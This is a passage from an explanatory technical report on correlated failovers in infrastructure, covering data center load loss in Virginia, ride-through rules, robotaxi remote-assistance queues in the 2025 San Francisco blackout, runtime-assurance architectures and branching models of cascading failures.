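With 100 units, a failover probability of 1 percent and β = 0.1, the first term is 0.1 percent and the second is negligible. If the units were independent, the probability would be 0.01^100, or 10^-200. As in the earlier example of ten units, the expected number of failovers is about the same either way, and only the large events differ. Ten or more of the 100 units fail over together about once in 13 million periods if they are independent, and about once in a thousand periods with β = 0.1.

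Choosing β is hard. A hypothetical site with four unplanned transfers in two years, three during regional events and one from a fault in its own switchgear, would have a β of 0.75. The Dominion zone had three large transfers between July 2024 and July 2026, including one of about 1,500 MW in February 2025, so a value of 0.1 could easily be too low there.

The model's main weakness is that it assumes a common cause affects every unit. Dominion's two large data center areas in Northern Virginia have recorded peaks of 4,248 and 2,186 MW, though not at the same time. The 3,869 MW of load that left the grid in 2026 is about 60 percent of the sum of those peaks, so a shared cause evidently affected many sites but not all of them.

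A modeler can handle this by dividing the units into cohorts that share a vendor, a software version or a group of settings. Suppose the 100 units form four cohorts of 25, each with its own common cause and the same p and β. The probability that a particular cohort fails over as a group is still 0.1 percent, and the probability that at least one does is about 0.4 percent. All four would fail over together only once in a trillion periods. Treating the cohorts as independent is reasonable for a faulty software update from one vendor, but wrong for a transmission line fault that reaches all four at once.

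For grid faults, the simulation should represent the cause directly:

1. Draw a fault with its location and reclosing schedule, and calculate the voltage at every site during each dip.
2. Update each site's stored dips and compare them with that site's own thresholds, delays and counter.
3. Move the sites that meet their conditions to backup, then recalculate voltage and frequency for the rest.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until no more sites leave, then apply each site's return rule.

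Joint failovers then follow from the shared settings, so the modeler doesn't have to guess their probability. The beta factor is still useful for shared causes that the simulation leaves out, such as a software bug, but adding a β for line faults to these steps would count the same joint failovers twice.

### Identical thresholds and spread thresholds

A hypothetical example shows how much the similarity of the settings matters. A region has 100 data centers of 30 MW each. In the first version, every site moves to backup power when the voltage falls below 0.85 per unit. In the second, the sites' thresholds are spread evenly from 0.70 to 0.90 per unit.

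| Lowest voltage (per unit) | Loss with identical thresholds (MW) | Loss with spread thresholds (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.86 | 0 | 600 |
| 0.84 | 3,000 | 900 |
| 0.75 | 3,000 | 2,250 |
| 0.65 | 3,000 | 3,000 |

With identical thresholds, a voltage difference of 0.02 separates no loss from a loss of 3,000 MW. With spread thresholds, the loss grows gradually, but mild dips, which are more common, now remove some load every time. Spreading the thresholds is probably better for a grid that can easily absorb a loss of 900 MW but not one of 3,000 MW.

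Spreading the thresholds doesn't help with deep dips like those of 2024, which reached 0.25 to 0.40 per unit, below every threshold in the example. Giving sites different counter settings would have helped, because some would have switched to backup power at the third dip, others at the fourth and others not at all.

Different delays can help even more when low voltage persists. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the voltage stays at 0.84 and each site that leaves raises it by 0.0015. If all 100 sites have the same threshold and delay, they all leave before the rise can help. If their delays differ so that they leave one at a time, the voltage passes the 0.85 threshold after the seventh site leaves. The other 93 sites stay, and the loss is 210 MW.

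With the same numbers, a second wave of disconnections can start. If all 100 sites leave together, they raise the voltage by 0.15 in total. When the original problem clears, the voltage rises to 1.15 instead of returning to 1.00, and any other equipment with an upper limit of 1.10 may disconnect. If only seven sites had left, the voltage would return to about 1.01. A real grid does not respond linearly, and capacitors and generators would correct part of the rise, so a power-flow program has to calculate the actual values.

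The size of later waves therefore depends partly on how much the settings differ.

### Rules for staying connected

Regulators call the ability to stay connected through a disturbance *ride-through*, and they have dealt with the same problem in power generation. Inverters at wind and solar plants also used to disconnect during minor disturbances because of their settings, according to Emanuel Bernabeu, the chair of PJM's operating committee, quoted in PJM Inside Lines. PJM and its members approved voluntary guidelines for the inverters in 2019.

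On July 16, 2026, six days before the Virginia event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC to file binding standards for large computing loads, including data centers, by December 31. POWER Magazine's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards* says a plan for further standards is due on March 1, 2027, while Henry's *Large Load Risk* gives the date as March 31.

The first standards passed their final industry ballot in October. Walton (2026) reported in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* that they apply to computing loads of at least 50 MW that connect at 100 kilovolts or more. On December 2, Patel (2026) reported in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* that NERC and PJM had submitted separate proposals to FERC in November.

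NERC's first phase covers connection requirements and the data that planners need for their models, including data on tripping and recovery. It would not by itself have prevented the Virginia transfers. PJM expects NERC's minimum requirements for voltage and frequency ride-through in 2027. The modeling data could be useful sooner, because they would replace assumptions such as ERCOT's 0.75 per unit with each site's actual settings.

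PJM wants its own ride-through rules to take effect earlier, on January 16, 2027, with a year for existing sites to comply. It already serves about 10 GW of large computing load and forecasts up to 30 GW more by 2030. PJM's *Draft of Ride Through Tariff and Manual Revisions for Large Computational Loads* (2026), from September, sets these minimum times for a site to stay connected:

| Voltage (per unit) | Minimum time connected |
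|---|---|
| Above 1.10, up to 1.20 | 1 second |
| 0.90 to 1.10 | No time limit |
| 0.80 to just below 0.90 | 2 seconds |
| 0.50 to just below 0.80 | 0.5 seconds |
| Below 0.50 | 0.25 seconds |

Once the voltage recovers, the site must return to at least 90 percent of its earlier demand within two seconds, unless studies show that the grid needs a slower recovery.

None of the 2024 dips lasted longer than 66 milliseconds, so a site could meet every limit in this table and still move to backup at the third dip because of its counter. Under a separate clause in the draft, a site therefore may not move to backup solely because it has counted a certain number of dips. If its equipment makes a counter unavoidable, the site must be able to stay connected through at least six dips in 90 seconds, which would be just enough to cover the sequences of 2024 and 2026. A counter set to six would trigger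 at the sixth dip, so it would have to be set to seven.

Some local rules are weaker on this point. *PJM LCL Ride-through Requirements* (Egan and Choi, 2026) lists the requirements of two utilities in PJM's region. Dominion requires sites to ride through at least six reclosing attempts of 50 to 70 milliseconds each. American Electric Power requires them to ride through only two consecutive voltage excursions, so a counter set to three would meet its requirement. A simulation of the region should therefore assign counter settings by utility as well as by vendor.

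PJM claims that its proposed rules would have reduced the impact of the July 2026 event if the sites had followed them. This is likely, since the rules address both repeated dips and brief high voltage. But the 50 MW limit applies to each site, and a group of smaller sites can be just as disruptive. The 100 data centers of 30 MW in the invented example would all be exempt, even though together they can remove 3,000 MW. An earlier NERC draft, which Savalia describes, would have covered sites of 20 MW and up.

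A common minimum delay could also create a new group of data centers that switch to backup power together. If every owner sets the delay for voltages of 0.80 to 0.90 per unit to two seconds, a 2.1-second disturbance in that range takes them all off the grid. Owners who can exceed the minimum could choose different delays above it, and a modeler can test how much this helps by simulating the same fault with identical delays and then with varied ones.

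### Learned controllers with the same model or detector

The steps for simulating grid faults apply almost unchanged to learned controllers. If a thousand inverters use the same neural network and the same out-of-distribution detector, they form a cohort, and a disturbance that triggers one detector may trigger them all. A designer may also require several anomalies in a row before a failover, which makes the detector's response depend on earlier events, as the counter's does. Learned controllers can also switch in a second wave. When many units switch to their backups, the rest receive measurements that may be unlike anything in the training data, and this alone can trigger their detectors. Any jump in output at the switch would add to the effect.

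The Virginia events cannot be used to estimate a failover rate or β for learned controllers, and they provide no evidence about a detector's miss rate. The sites switched when they could probably have stayed connected, which resembles a false alarm. In a fleet that shares a network, every detector can also miss the same error, so that no unit fails over when all of them should.

A counter is also much easier to predict, because an engineer can calculate from its settings which sequences of dips will trigger it. The boundary of a learned detector is usually too complicated to calculate this way, so an engineer has to find it by testing. Owners may need years to change the protection equipment at hundreds of sites, whereas a vendor can update the network or threshold in a fleet of learned detectors overnight, which can correct a shared flaw or introduce one.

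Identical detectors need not all respond alike, because each receives its own measurements. One way to represent this is to split each unit's anomaly score into a shared part Z and a local part e:

score = √ρ Z + √(1 − ρ) e.

Both parts follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and ρ is the correlation between the scores of any two units. If each of 100 units fails over when its score exceeds 2.33, each does so 1 percent of the time. With ρ = 0.5 and Z at its mean of 0, a unit fails over about once in 2,000 cases. When Z reaches 3, which happens about once in 740 cases, roughly 39 of the 100 units fail over together. Unlike the beta-factor model, this model produces joint failovers of every size.

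An engineer can estimate ρ by running each site's measurements from recorded disturbances through the detector and checking how closely the scores agree. The records should include severe disturbances, because scores that vary independently in calm weather may all rise together in a storm. If the units retrain separately, the engineer has to repeat the estimate as their networks diverge.

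## Robotaxis that all asked for help during the San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire in San Francisco led to a power failure that affected 130,000 customers at one point, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Many traffic lights went dark, and Waymo's driverless taxis then stalled at intersections and in traffic lanes. These vehicles had a learned driver, unlike the conventional equipment and software involved in the Virginia and Amazon failovers.

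Waymo's driving software relies on trained neural networks. When it has low confidence about how to proceed, its fallback is to stop the car and request help from a remote assistance agent, rather than switch to a verified controller. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains that the agent sends advice without taking control, and the software then typically drives on. The whole fleet shares these agents, so the robotaxis had to compete for help. The data centers in Virginia also had a common trigger, but each had its own batteries and generators.

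### An afternoon of dark signals

Waymo gave its explanation three days later in *Autonomously navigating the real world*. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask an agent to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and some cars waited in the road for an answer.

Waymo (2026) added details in a January filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. The city's transport agency replied in February with SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Together they give this timeline:

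| Time (PM) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | Some traffic signals are already dark |
| 2:20 | Firefighters reach the burning substation and find a robotaxi blocking traffic |
| About 3:00 | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have power outages |
| About 5:00 | Requests for confirmation rise well above normal |
| 5:28 | An ambulance crew stuck behind a robotaxi calls Waymo |
| 5:43 | Dispatchers ask Waymo to remove a car that is blocking the way to another fire |
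| 5:55 | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6:00 to 8:00 | The city receives the most reports of robotaxi problems |

The backlog probably does not explain the car at the substation, which was in the way more than two hours before the surge. Experts quoted by Axios suspected that the cars had lost their cellular connection. According to Waymo, nearly all the stalled cars eventually drove on, which makes a general loss of communications unlikely, but local gaps in coverage could still have slowed some answers.

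### Counts without waiting times

According to Waymo's filing, 829 of its cars spent some time in the blackout area between noon and 11 PM. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. Over 96 percent of these ended with the car driving on by itself, and the rest with someone retrieving it. The county transportation authority reports at least 63 manual retrievals in its summary of a March hearing (SFCTA, 2026). It also reports that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but this figure must refer to stops, since only 829 cars were in the area.

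Waymo had at first withheld the number of stops as a trade secret. Its filing still omits the number of requests and the waiting times. A modeler cannot work these out from the number of stops, because a request that an agent answered within two minutes does not count as a stop, and some of the 1,593 stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. At the hearing, Waymo also declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

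In a later post on remote assistance, Waymo (2026) reported about 70 agents on duty worldwide in February for a fleet of 3,000 cars. If all 70 had been available to San Francisco and each request had taken one minute, they could have cleared 70 requests a minute. At that rate, 829 cars would have overloaded them if each had asked for help more often than about once every 12 minutes. A car in a blackout can meet many dark signals in 12 minutes, so a backlog is plausible even if each car asked about only a few of them. The true limit could be higher or lower, because the cars were not all there at once and the agents also had other cities to help.

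The delays also affected other people, according to city records. SFMTA identified 42 robotaxi incidents between 2 PM and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It considers the count of 42 too low because staff prioritized the emergency over paperwork. An ambulance arrived 40 minutes late, and one public transit vehicle lost 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on these calls, mostly on hold. The hotline was therefore a second shared source of help that ran out of capacity.

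### A safe stop that blocks the road

Braking to a stop is a common backup because it is simple and usually protects the vehicle. In simulations by Sinha and colleagues, aircraft braked to a stop when their vision failed. But a car that stops in an intersection may be safe itself and still block an ambulance.

Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* connects this to a gap in the industry's definitions. A driverless car that can't continue is supposed to reach a "minimal risk condition", but the standard that defines the term sets no minimum level of safety for that condition. Smith has argued for such a minimum for four years. He adds that a system that pauses in an active lane, where a human driver would not, should arguably lose its classification as level 4, the level at which a car needs no human to take over.

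A simulation should therefore record whether each stopped vehicle is safe, which part of the road it blocks, and for how long. If it records only safety, a run that leaves robotaxis stranded across the city will look like a complete success. Pulling over to the curb is a better backup than stopping in the lane, but it requires the learned driver to keep working a little longer, and a congested street may have no space to pull over.

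### A queue with a fixed number of staff

The simplest model of the shared helper is a queue. Let Q be the number of cars waiting, λ the number of new requests per minute and C the number that the staff can clear per minute. While anyone is waiting, the queue changes at the rate

Q′ = λ − C.

In a hypothetical example, the staff can clear 20 requests a minute, but 30 a minute arrive for half an hour. The queue grows by 10 cars a minute and reaches 300, so the next car to ask will wait 300/20 = 15 minutes. If requests then fall to 10 a minute, the queue takes another half hour to empty. Over the hour, 1,200 cars ask for help and wait 7.5 minutes on average.

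About 1,040 of those 1,200 cars wait longer than two minutes, even though demand exceeds capacity by only 50 percent. If a wait of more than two minutes counts as a failure of the backup, its failure probability b is close to zero on a normal day and about 87 percent during this hour. The formula p = m + (1 − m)b still holds, but b now depends on how many other cars need help, which testing one car at a time would never reveal.

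The capacity C also depends on how long each request takes. Ten agents who need 30 seconds per request can clear 20 requests a minute. If a chaotic intersection takes 45 seconds to assess, the same agents can clear only 13.3 a minute. The half-hour surge then leaves 500 cars waiting and a delay of 37.5 minutes, two and a half times as long as with 30-second requests.

### How fleet size limits the queue

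The queue cannot grow forever, because a car that is already waiting does not send a new request. Let N be the number of cars in the blackout area and r the rate at which each moving car asks for help. New requests then arrive at the rate

λ = r(N − Q),

and in a long blackout the queue settles where λ equals C, at Q = N − C/r. If rN is below C, no lasting queue forms at all.

Suppose again that the staff can clear 20 requests a minute, and that each moving car asks once every 20 minutes on average:

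| Cars in the blackout area | Cars waiting | Delay (minutes) | Share of cars waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 600 | 200 | 10 | 33% |
| 800 | 400 | 20 | 50% |
| 1,200 | 800 | 40 | 67% |

With up to 400 cars, the protocol works and the agents have time to spare. Beyond that, the delay rises quickly. Going from 600 to 1,200 cars quadruples it, but if the company also doubles its staff, the delay stays at 10 minutes. The delay depends on how many cars are in the blackout area, so a company with 600 cars would have no trouble in an outage that affected only half of them.

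### Blocked cars that create more requests

In San Francisco, waiting cars affected the others, contrary to the table's assumption. A quarter of SFMTA's 42 incidents involved more than one driverless car, and Smith noticed images of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a *Fast Company* investigation, mentions six cars blocking an intersection at Fisherman's Wharf and seven blocking a road at Alamo Square.

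A modeler can add this feedback by letting each waiting car make the moving ones ask more often:

λ = (r + gQ)(N − Q),

where g is the strength of the effect. Take 600 cars, with r at 0.05 per minute as before and g at 0.0003. With 100 cars waiting, a moving car then asks once every 12.5 minutes instead of every 20. The queue now settles at 500 cars instead of 200, and the delay is 25 minutes.

When the power returns, r falls to 0.01, and the whole fleet would normally send only six requests a minute, less than a third of what the staff can handle. But the queue shrinks only from 500 to 467 and stays there, because the waiting cars send new requests as fast as the agents answer them. The queue empties by itself only if fewer than 100 cars are waiting when the power returns, and in this example it passes 100 after about seven minutes.

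The jam can be cleared in two ways. If the staff can clear slightly more than 30 requests a minute, the queue empties from any starting point. The company can also park 120 of the 133 cars that are still moving, as long as they are out of the way. These numbers are invented, and a model of a real city would need a street map, but the example shows why a late response can require much more than an early one. In San Francisco, service was suspended about 55 minutes after the surge began, and reports peaked after the suspension. The suspension stopped new trips, but cars on their way to a depot still had to cross dark intersections.

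The order in which agents answer requests also matters. If six robotaxis stand in a line and the front car's request is last in the queue, the other five stay blocked even after agents answer them. Smith suggests that a company may have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if its software treats each car as independent. A simulation should let a car move after an answer only if the road ahead is clear, and otherwise return it to the queue. Waymo told the March hearing that it had created a triage system for operational problems.

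### An untested emergency mode, or a protocol the fleet outgrew

Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called the event an "operational management failure" in Fortune (2025) and saw no software failure in the cars. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), he argued that regulators should now demand proof that the fleet can handle an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, wants backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Both experts would require additional permits once a fleet grows beyond a certain size.

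Waymo says its confirmation checks follow a cautious protocol from its early deployment, when each check was little burden. The protocol had worked in smaller outages, and the company says it is now adjusting the protocol to the size of its fleet. In its filing, Waymo called the circumstances a novel challenge and saw no need for the regulator to address them with new rules.

The queue model makes Waymo's account of the mechanism believable, since a protocol can work perfectly with 400 cars and badly with 800. But it also supports Koopman's criticism. Success in small outages is very little evidence of how the protocol will perform in a large one if the staff had spare capacity in all the small ones. Waymo knew how fast its fleet was growing and could have found the limit beforehand with a calculation or a drill. It had also had a warning about the hotline. According to SFMTA, dispatchers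 made five calls totaling 38 minutes on June 8, 2025, without getting an effective response, and Waymo addressed the problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

### The update and the stalls that followed

Waymo has since added an alert that goes off when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. The company can also mark a region as blacked out. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) quotes a Waymo director telling the hearing that cars in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights. In the model, marking a region lowers r, which is more effective than adding a few agents because it prevents the queue from forming.

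Neither the filing nor the hearing reports include a measurement of the effect. The update also removes a human check from every car in the region at once, so if the learned driver misjudges a certain kind of dark intersection, an agent can no longer catch the mistake. Whether this is a good trade depends on how often agents used to correct the cars, which Waymo has not published either. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that none of the seven companies that answered a Senate inquiry disclosed how often remote assistants intervene.

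Later incidents had different triggers, so they do not test the update. Mission Local (2026) reported that on July 4, 2026, robotaxis ran out of battery in heavy holiday traffic and other stalled robotaxis blocked the tow trucks. The towing crews were another shared backup that the fleet obstructed. On November 18, several cars stalled on flooded streets, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck on* (2026).

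Five days later, Waymo stopped its Bay Area service at 4 AM, ahead of forecast storms (Los Angeles Times, *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms*, 2026). In the model, this reduces N before the surge begins. It works well for storms because they can be forecast, but a substation fire or an earthquake leaves no time for it.

A new California law may give modelers some waiting-time data of the kind missing for 2025. From July 1, 2028, robotaxi companies will have to report more about their response times to incidents and tell local authorities where their vehicles are during a system-wide failure, according to Engadget's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (2026). Companies will also face penalties if their cars block first responders for more than 30 minutes in an emergency.

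### Finite capacity for every shared backup

A simulation should give every shared backup a finite capacity, including staff, spare generation and communications. If 100 microgrids each rely on 5 MW from the same 200 MW reserve, each will appear to have enough backup power when studied separately, but only 40 can use it at the same time. A communication link that carries every request for help also has a limit, and if it fails, C drops to zero however many agents are on duty.

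For each shared backup, the model needs these entries:

- The capacity, and how long one request takes in an emergency as well as on a normal day.
- The units that can call on it, including those outside the affected area.
- The order in which it serves them.
- What a unit does while it waits: whether it blocks others, drains its battery or asks again.
- Whether the original event also weakens the backup. The blackout reached Waymo's own facilities two hours before the surge in requests.

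Because the request rate is unknown here, the modeler should vary it and look for the rate at which the queue starts to grow. That rate is more useful than an average delay, because the delay is close to zero below it and can rise to half an hour or more just above it.

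## Whether fallbacks limit how far a cascade spreads

"Fallbacks limit cascades" can mean that large cascades become rarer, that the average cascade shrinks, or that no cascade can exceed a certain size. Evidence for one claim may not support another. Suppose that without a fallback, 1,000 disturbances each take down ten sites. With the fallback, 999 take down one site each and the last takes down 1,000. The average falls from ten sites to about two, but the largest cascade is a hundred times as big. A grid operator who keeps reserves for a loss of known size would be worse off with the fallback.

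### When separate proofs add up to a maximum

Fallbacks can, in principle, put a firm upper limit on the size of a cascade. If every backup provably keeps its unit safe whatever the neighboring units do, a problem in one unit can never make another fail, and the cascade includes only the units that the original disturbance removed. The difficulty is proving safety for everything the neighbors might do. The solar inverter's certificate, for example, covers only one set of neighbors.

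*A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2017) combines guarantees through contracts. Each component's contract states what it assumes about the others and what it guarantees in return. Under the paper's proof rule, if component 1 guarantees q whenever p holds, and component 2 guarantees p unconditionally, then the two together guarantee q.

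Phan and colleagues apply this to a simulated rover that must never run out of power. One component plans the mission and another steers. When the battery runs low, the planner's backup sends the rover back to the last power station it passed. This is safe only if the steering component can get there on the remaining energy. Its normal controller doesn't guarantee this, but its backup retraces the outward path using a known amount of energy. When the planner switches to its backup, the steering component must therefore switch too, which they call coordinated switching.

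In the proof, one failover deliberately triggers others. This is harmless inside a rover, but in a power grid each additional failover may move load. The 2017 design also requires the system to be safe when every component is on its backup at once. Infrastructure owners would have to check this for the whole system, since the Virginia data centers show that it isn't enough for each owner to check only its own site.

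The rover example also shows how much a guarantee can depend on one number. In the simulation, the rover turned back with 29.07 units of charge and reached the station with 0.07. The calculation assumed that the return trip would use no more energy than the trip out. If the return had used even 1 percent more energy, the rover would have stopped short of the station. An engineer can allow for such errors with a safety margin in the contract, but has to know how large the errors can be.

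A central decision module could avoid contracts by considering every combination of learned and backup controllers, but 30 units have more than a billion combinations.

### Guarantees between neighbors

The contract rule requires a component whose guarantee depends on nothing else. In a grid, each inverter's voltage depends on its neighbors' voltages, and theirs depend on its own, so the argument would be circular. Induction over time avoids this. If all units are recoverable now, each decision module only has to ensure that its unit is still recoverable one control period later.

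In *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems*, Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues (2020) give every unit its own decision module and backup, which use only the states of that unit and its neighbors. When a safety condition involves two units, the method splits it in half. For example, if two units may together add at most 10 MW to a shared line, each keeps to 5 MW. This is safe without the units having to agree on a split, but it loses some performance. Additions of 7 and 1 MW would also be safe together, yet the first unit has to cut back to 5 MW.

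In a simulated flock of 15 robots, the ordinary controller let robots come too close several times, but with the fallback they never did, and the backups were in control only 2.47 percent of the time. In a microgrid with four inverters, the voltages stayed within their limits for the whole two-second simulation, though each switch changed the voltage suddenly. The ordinary controllers in these experiments were simple rules, but the proof would also cover learned ones.

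The theorem requires every unit to run the scheme and start in a recoverable state. A cascade usually begins with an event that breaks the second condition, such as a short circuit that pushes several units out of the recoverable region. An engineer can account for this by including the loss of other units among the events each proof covers. If every proof covers the loss of any two units, a disturbance that removes one or two cannot spread, but the proofs set no limit on the spread of a disturbance that removes three.

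Mehmood and colleagues also assume that each unit measures its neighbors' states accurately. Each neighbor adds a constraint, and they assume in their proof that at least one action satisfies all the constraints. In the microgrid, each inverter's certificate uses only its own phase angle, frequency and voltage, and they do not state what range of neighboring voltages the certificate allows.

Another weakness is the definition of "safe". The microgrid's limits allow voltage to fall 0.4 per unit below normal or rise 0.2 above it. Under PJM's draft rules, a data center may disconnect from the grid after half a second at 0.65 per unit, which is within the microgrid's limits. All four inverters could therefore meet their safety guarantees while the customers around them disconnected.

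The assumptions can also be wrong in many units at once. Suppose each of 1,000 units has a 1 in 1,000 chance that its proof doesn't fit the real equipment. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one proof is wrong is 63 percent. If all the units share one model and one proof, the chance is 0.1 percent, but if that proof is wrong, all the guarantees fail together.

Another option is to check a joint plan during operation. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021), the decision module always keeps the last plan that passed its check, as in the designs that Hobbs and colleagues describe, but one plan covers a whole group. In one simulation, neural networks steered 15 F-16 aircraft across a circle, and the checked plans kept them 1,500 feet apart. A grid operator could similarly check whether the grid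 would survive if every unit in a region switched to its backup now. The check would need an accurate model of the grid, though, and a cascade may change the grid faster than anyone can update the model.

### A branching model with invented numbers

Where no proof covers all the units, the spread of a cascade depends on probabilities. A branching model describes it by the number of new failures that each failure causes. All the numbers in this one are invented:

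- Each failed site stresses three others.
- At a stressed site, the learned controller is about to act unsafely half the time.
- The detector misses 10 percent of these errors, so m = 0.10.
- The backup fails in 5 percent of calls, so b = 0.05.

Without a fallback, each failure causes 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 more on average, so the cascade tends to grow. With the fallback, the per-demand formula gives a failure probability of 0.145 for each dangerous error. Each failure then causes 3 × 0.5 × 0.145 = 0.2175 more. The average cascade, including the site that failed first, is

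1 + 0.2175 + 0.2175² + … = 1/(1 − 0.2175) = 1.28 sites.

A cascade tends to die out if each failure causes fewer than one new failure on average, and it can keep growing if each causes more than one. Real grids seem to have a similar threshold. *A criticality approach to monitoring cascading failure risk and failure propagation* (Dobson, Carreras and Newman, 2004) reports evidence from several models that the risk of a cascade rises sharply at a critical loading. A modest increase in load can therefore raise the risk much more near that point than far below it.

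Above the line, a cascade may still die out by luck. Let q be the probability that it does when it starts with one failure and there is no fallback. Each of the three stressed sites must either survive, with probability 0.5, or fail and start a cascade that itself dies out, with probability 0.5q. This gives

q = (0.5 + 0.5q)³,

and the solution is q = √5 − 2, or about 0.236. The cascade therefore runs on with probability 0.764.

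A large cascade could continue forever in the model, but a real region has a limited number of sites. If a region has 1,000 sites and each failure stresses three of them at random, the share z that fails in a large cascade is approximately the solution of z = 1 − e^(−1.5z). This gives z = 0.583, or about 583 sites.

The fallback makes such a cascade extremely unlikely, and even a cascade of ten or more sites occurs in only about 26 of every million disturbances. But the fallback doesn't set a maximum cascade size, because the model allows a long series of misses.

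### When all the detectors miss together

So far, each detector's misses have been independent of the others'. Now suppose that in 5 percent of disturbances, every detector misses every error, perhaps because a storm produces measurements that none of them flags as dangerous. In the other 95 percent, each detector misses 5.3 percent of errors, which keeps its average miss rate at 10 percent.

In the bad 5 percent, the fallback might as well not exist. The cascade runs on with probability 0.764, so 3.8 percent of all disturbances become system-wide. For the region of 1,000 sites, the results are roughly:

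| Version | Disturbances that cost ten or more sites | Average sites lost | Size of a system-wide cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fallback | 77% | 446 | 583 |
| Fallback, independent misses | 0.0026% | 1.28 | practically never occurs |
| Fallback, shared misses | 3.8% | 23 | 583 |

Even with shared misses, the fallback makes system-wide cascades 20 times rarer and reduces the average loss by about 95 percent. But the system-wide cascades that still occur are as large as they were without the fallback.

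The two versions with a fallback have the same average miss rate, so an engineer who measured only that would expect the same result from both. Testing might even make the version with shared misses look better, because in 95 percent of disturbances it has fewer misses than the other version and loses an average of 1.18 sites instead of 1.28. A test with 13 disturbances has about an even chance of including no shared miss.

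Using different detectors helps much more if they fail independently. Suppose the sites are split into ten equal groups, each with its own type of detector, and each group's detectors go blind together in 5 percent of disturbances, independently of the other groups. With k groups blind, each failure causes an average of 0.15 + 0.135k further failures. This average exceeds one only if at least seven groups are blind at once, which happens in about one disturbance in 12 million.

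That figure is too optimistic to rely on. Detectors from ten vendors may have been trained on the same recorded disturbances and so miss the same events, and one storm can affect all of them. The calculation still shows that a modeler who wants to estimate the risk of a very large cascade should spend more effort on measuring how often detectors miss together than on refining the average miss rate.

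### When a safe failover disturbs the neighbors

In the model so far, a successful failover also has no effect on other sites, which was not true of the Virginia data centers. Let g be the average number of other sites that each safe failover stresses.

A stressed site has a 0.0725 chance of failing, and a failure stresses three others. Its chance of a safe failover is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.4275. The average number of newly stressed sites for each stressed site is therefore

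0.2175 + 0.4275g.

This reaches one at g = 1.83. Above that, failovers can sustain the cascade themselves, although more than 85 percent of the dangerous errors still end in a safe failover. Below it, the averages for a cascade that starts with one failed site are as follows, in a system so large that no site is stressed twice:

| Sites stressed by each safe failover (g) | Newly stressed sites per stressed site | Failed sites | Safe failovers |
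|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| 1.5 | 0.86 | 2.5 | 9.1 |
| 1.8 | 0.99 | 18 | 99 |

At g = 1.8, a study that counted only failed sites would report an average of 18 and leave out the 99 that had moved to their backups.

Better detection does little to limit the spread when failovers cause most of it. With g = 2.5, each stressed site stresses 1.29 others on average, and a detector that never missed would lower this only to 1.26. Stress still spreads less with the fallback than without it, because a failed site stresses three others. If a safe failover stressed more than three, each successful detection would increase the spread.

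False alarms make a cascade easier to sustain. Suppose the detector also triggers a failover at 20 percent of the stressed sites whose learned controllers would have acted safely, and the backup always works in these cases. Failovers can then sustain the cascade once g reaches 1.48, instead of 1.83. The per-demand failure formula ignores false alarms, so an engineer who tuned the detector with that formula alone would make it too sensitive.

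In the 2026 Virginia event, the first wave of data centers to leave the grid was 2,970 MW and the second was 1,099 MW, or 0.37 times the first. This ratio is not an estimate of g, because it compares the megawatts that left in each wave, whereas g counts stressed sites, many of which would stay connected. Part of the second wave may also have come from counters that responded to the original fault. If the ratio had stayed constant, a third wave of about 400 MW would have followed, but Dominion's timeline contains none. Switching off capacitor banks may have prevented it.

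A constant g is also unrealistic. One data center that leaves the grid may not disturb any others, while a hundred that leave in the same second may push the voltage past a limit everywhere. A detailed simulation should therefore recalculate the voltage after each group of failovers, as in the steps for the Virginia data centers, instead of using g as an input.

### Fewer small blackouts and more large ones

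These calculations keep the load on the system fixed, but operators and investors respond to reliability. In *Exploring Complex Systems Aspects of Blackout Risk and Mitigation*, Newman, Carreras and colleagues simulated a transmission grid and its upgrades over time, and found that measures against small blackouts can sometimes make large ones more frequent, because small and large blackouts are not independent.

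Small blackouts can prompt companies to strengthen their lines. If a new protection measure prevents these blackouts, the companies have less reason to invest, and growing demand moves the grid closer to its limits. A later disturbance that the measure cannot handle then hits a weaker grid.

The same could happen with fallbacks. Suppose operators in the invented region see few failures and gradually increase the load. Each failure now stresses six sites instead of three, and a stressed learned controller errs 80 percent of the time. The average loss in an ordinary disturbance is still only 1.9 sites, but when all the detectors miss together, nearly every cascade becomes system-wide. System-wide cascades rise from 3.8 to 5 percent of disturbances, and each one takes down about 990 sites instead of 583. The largest cascades are then bigger than they were before anyone installed a fallback.

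The blackout simulations are a good reason not to assume that the load stays the same, but they did not include learned controllers or fallbacks, so they are not evidence that operators would respond this way. Regulators could prevent the effect by requiring the same spare capacity as before, though the owners would lose part of the economic benefit.

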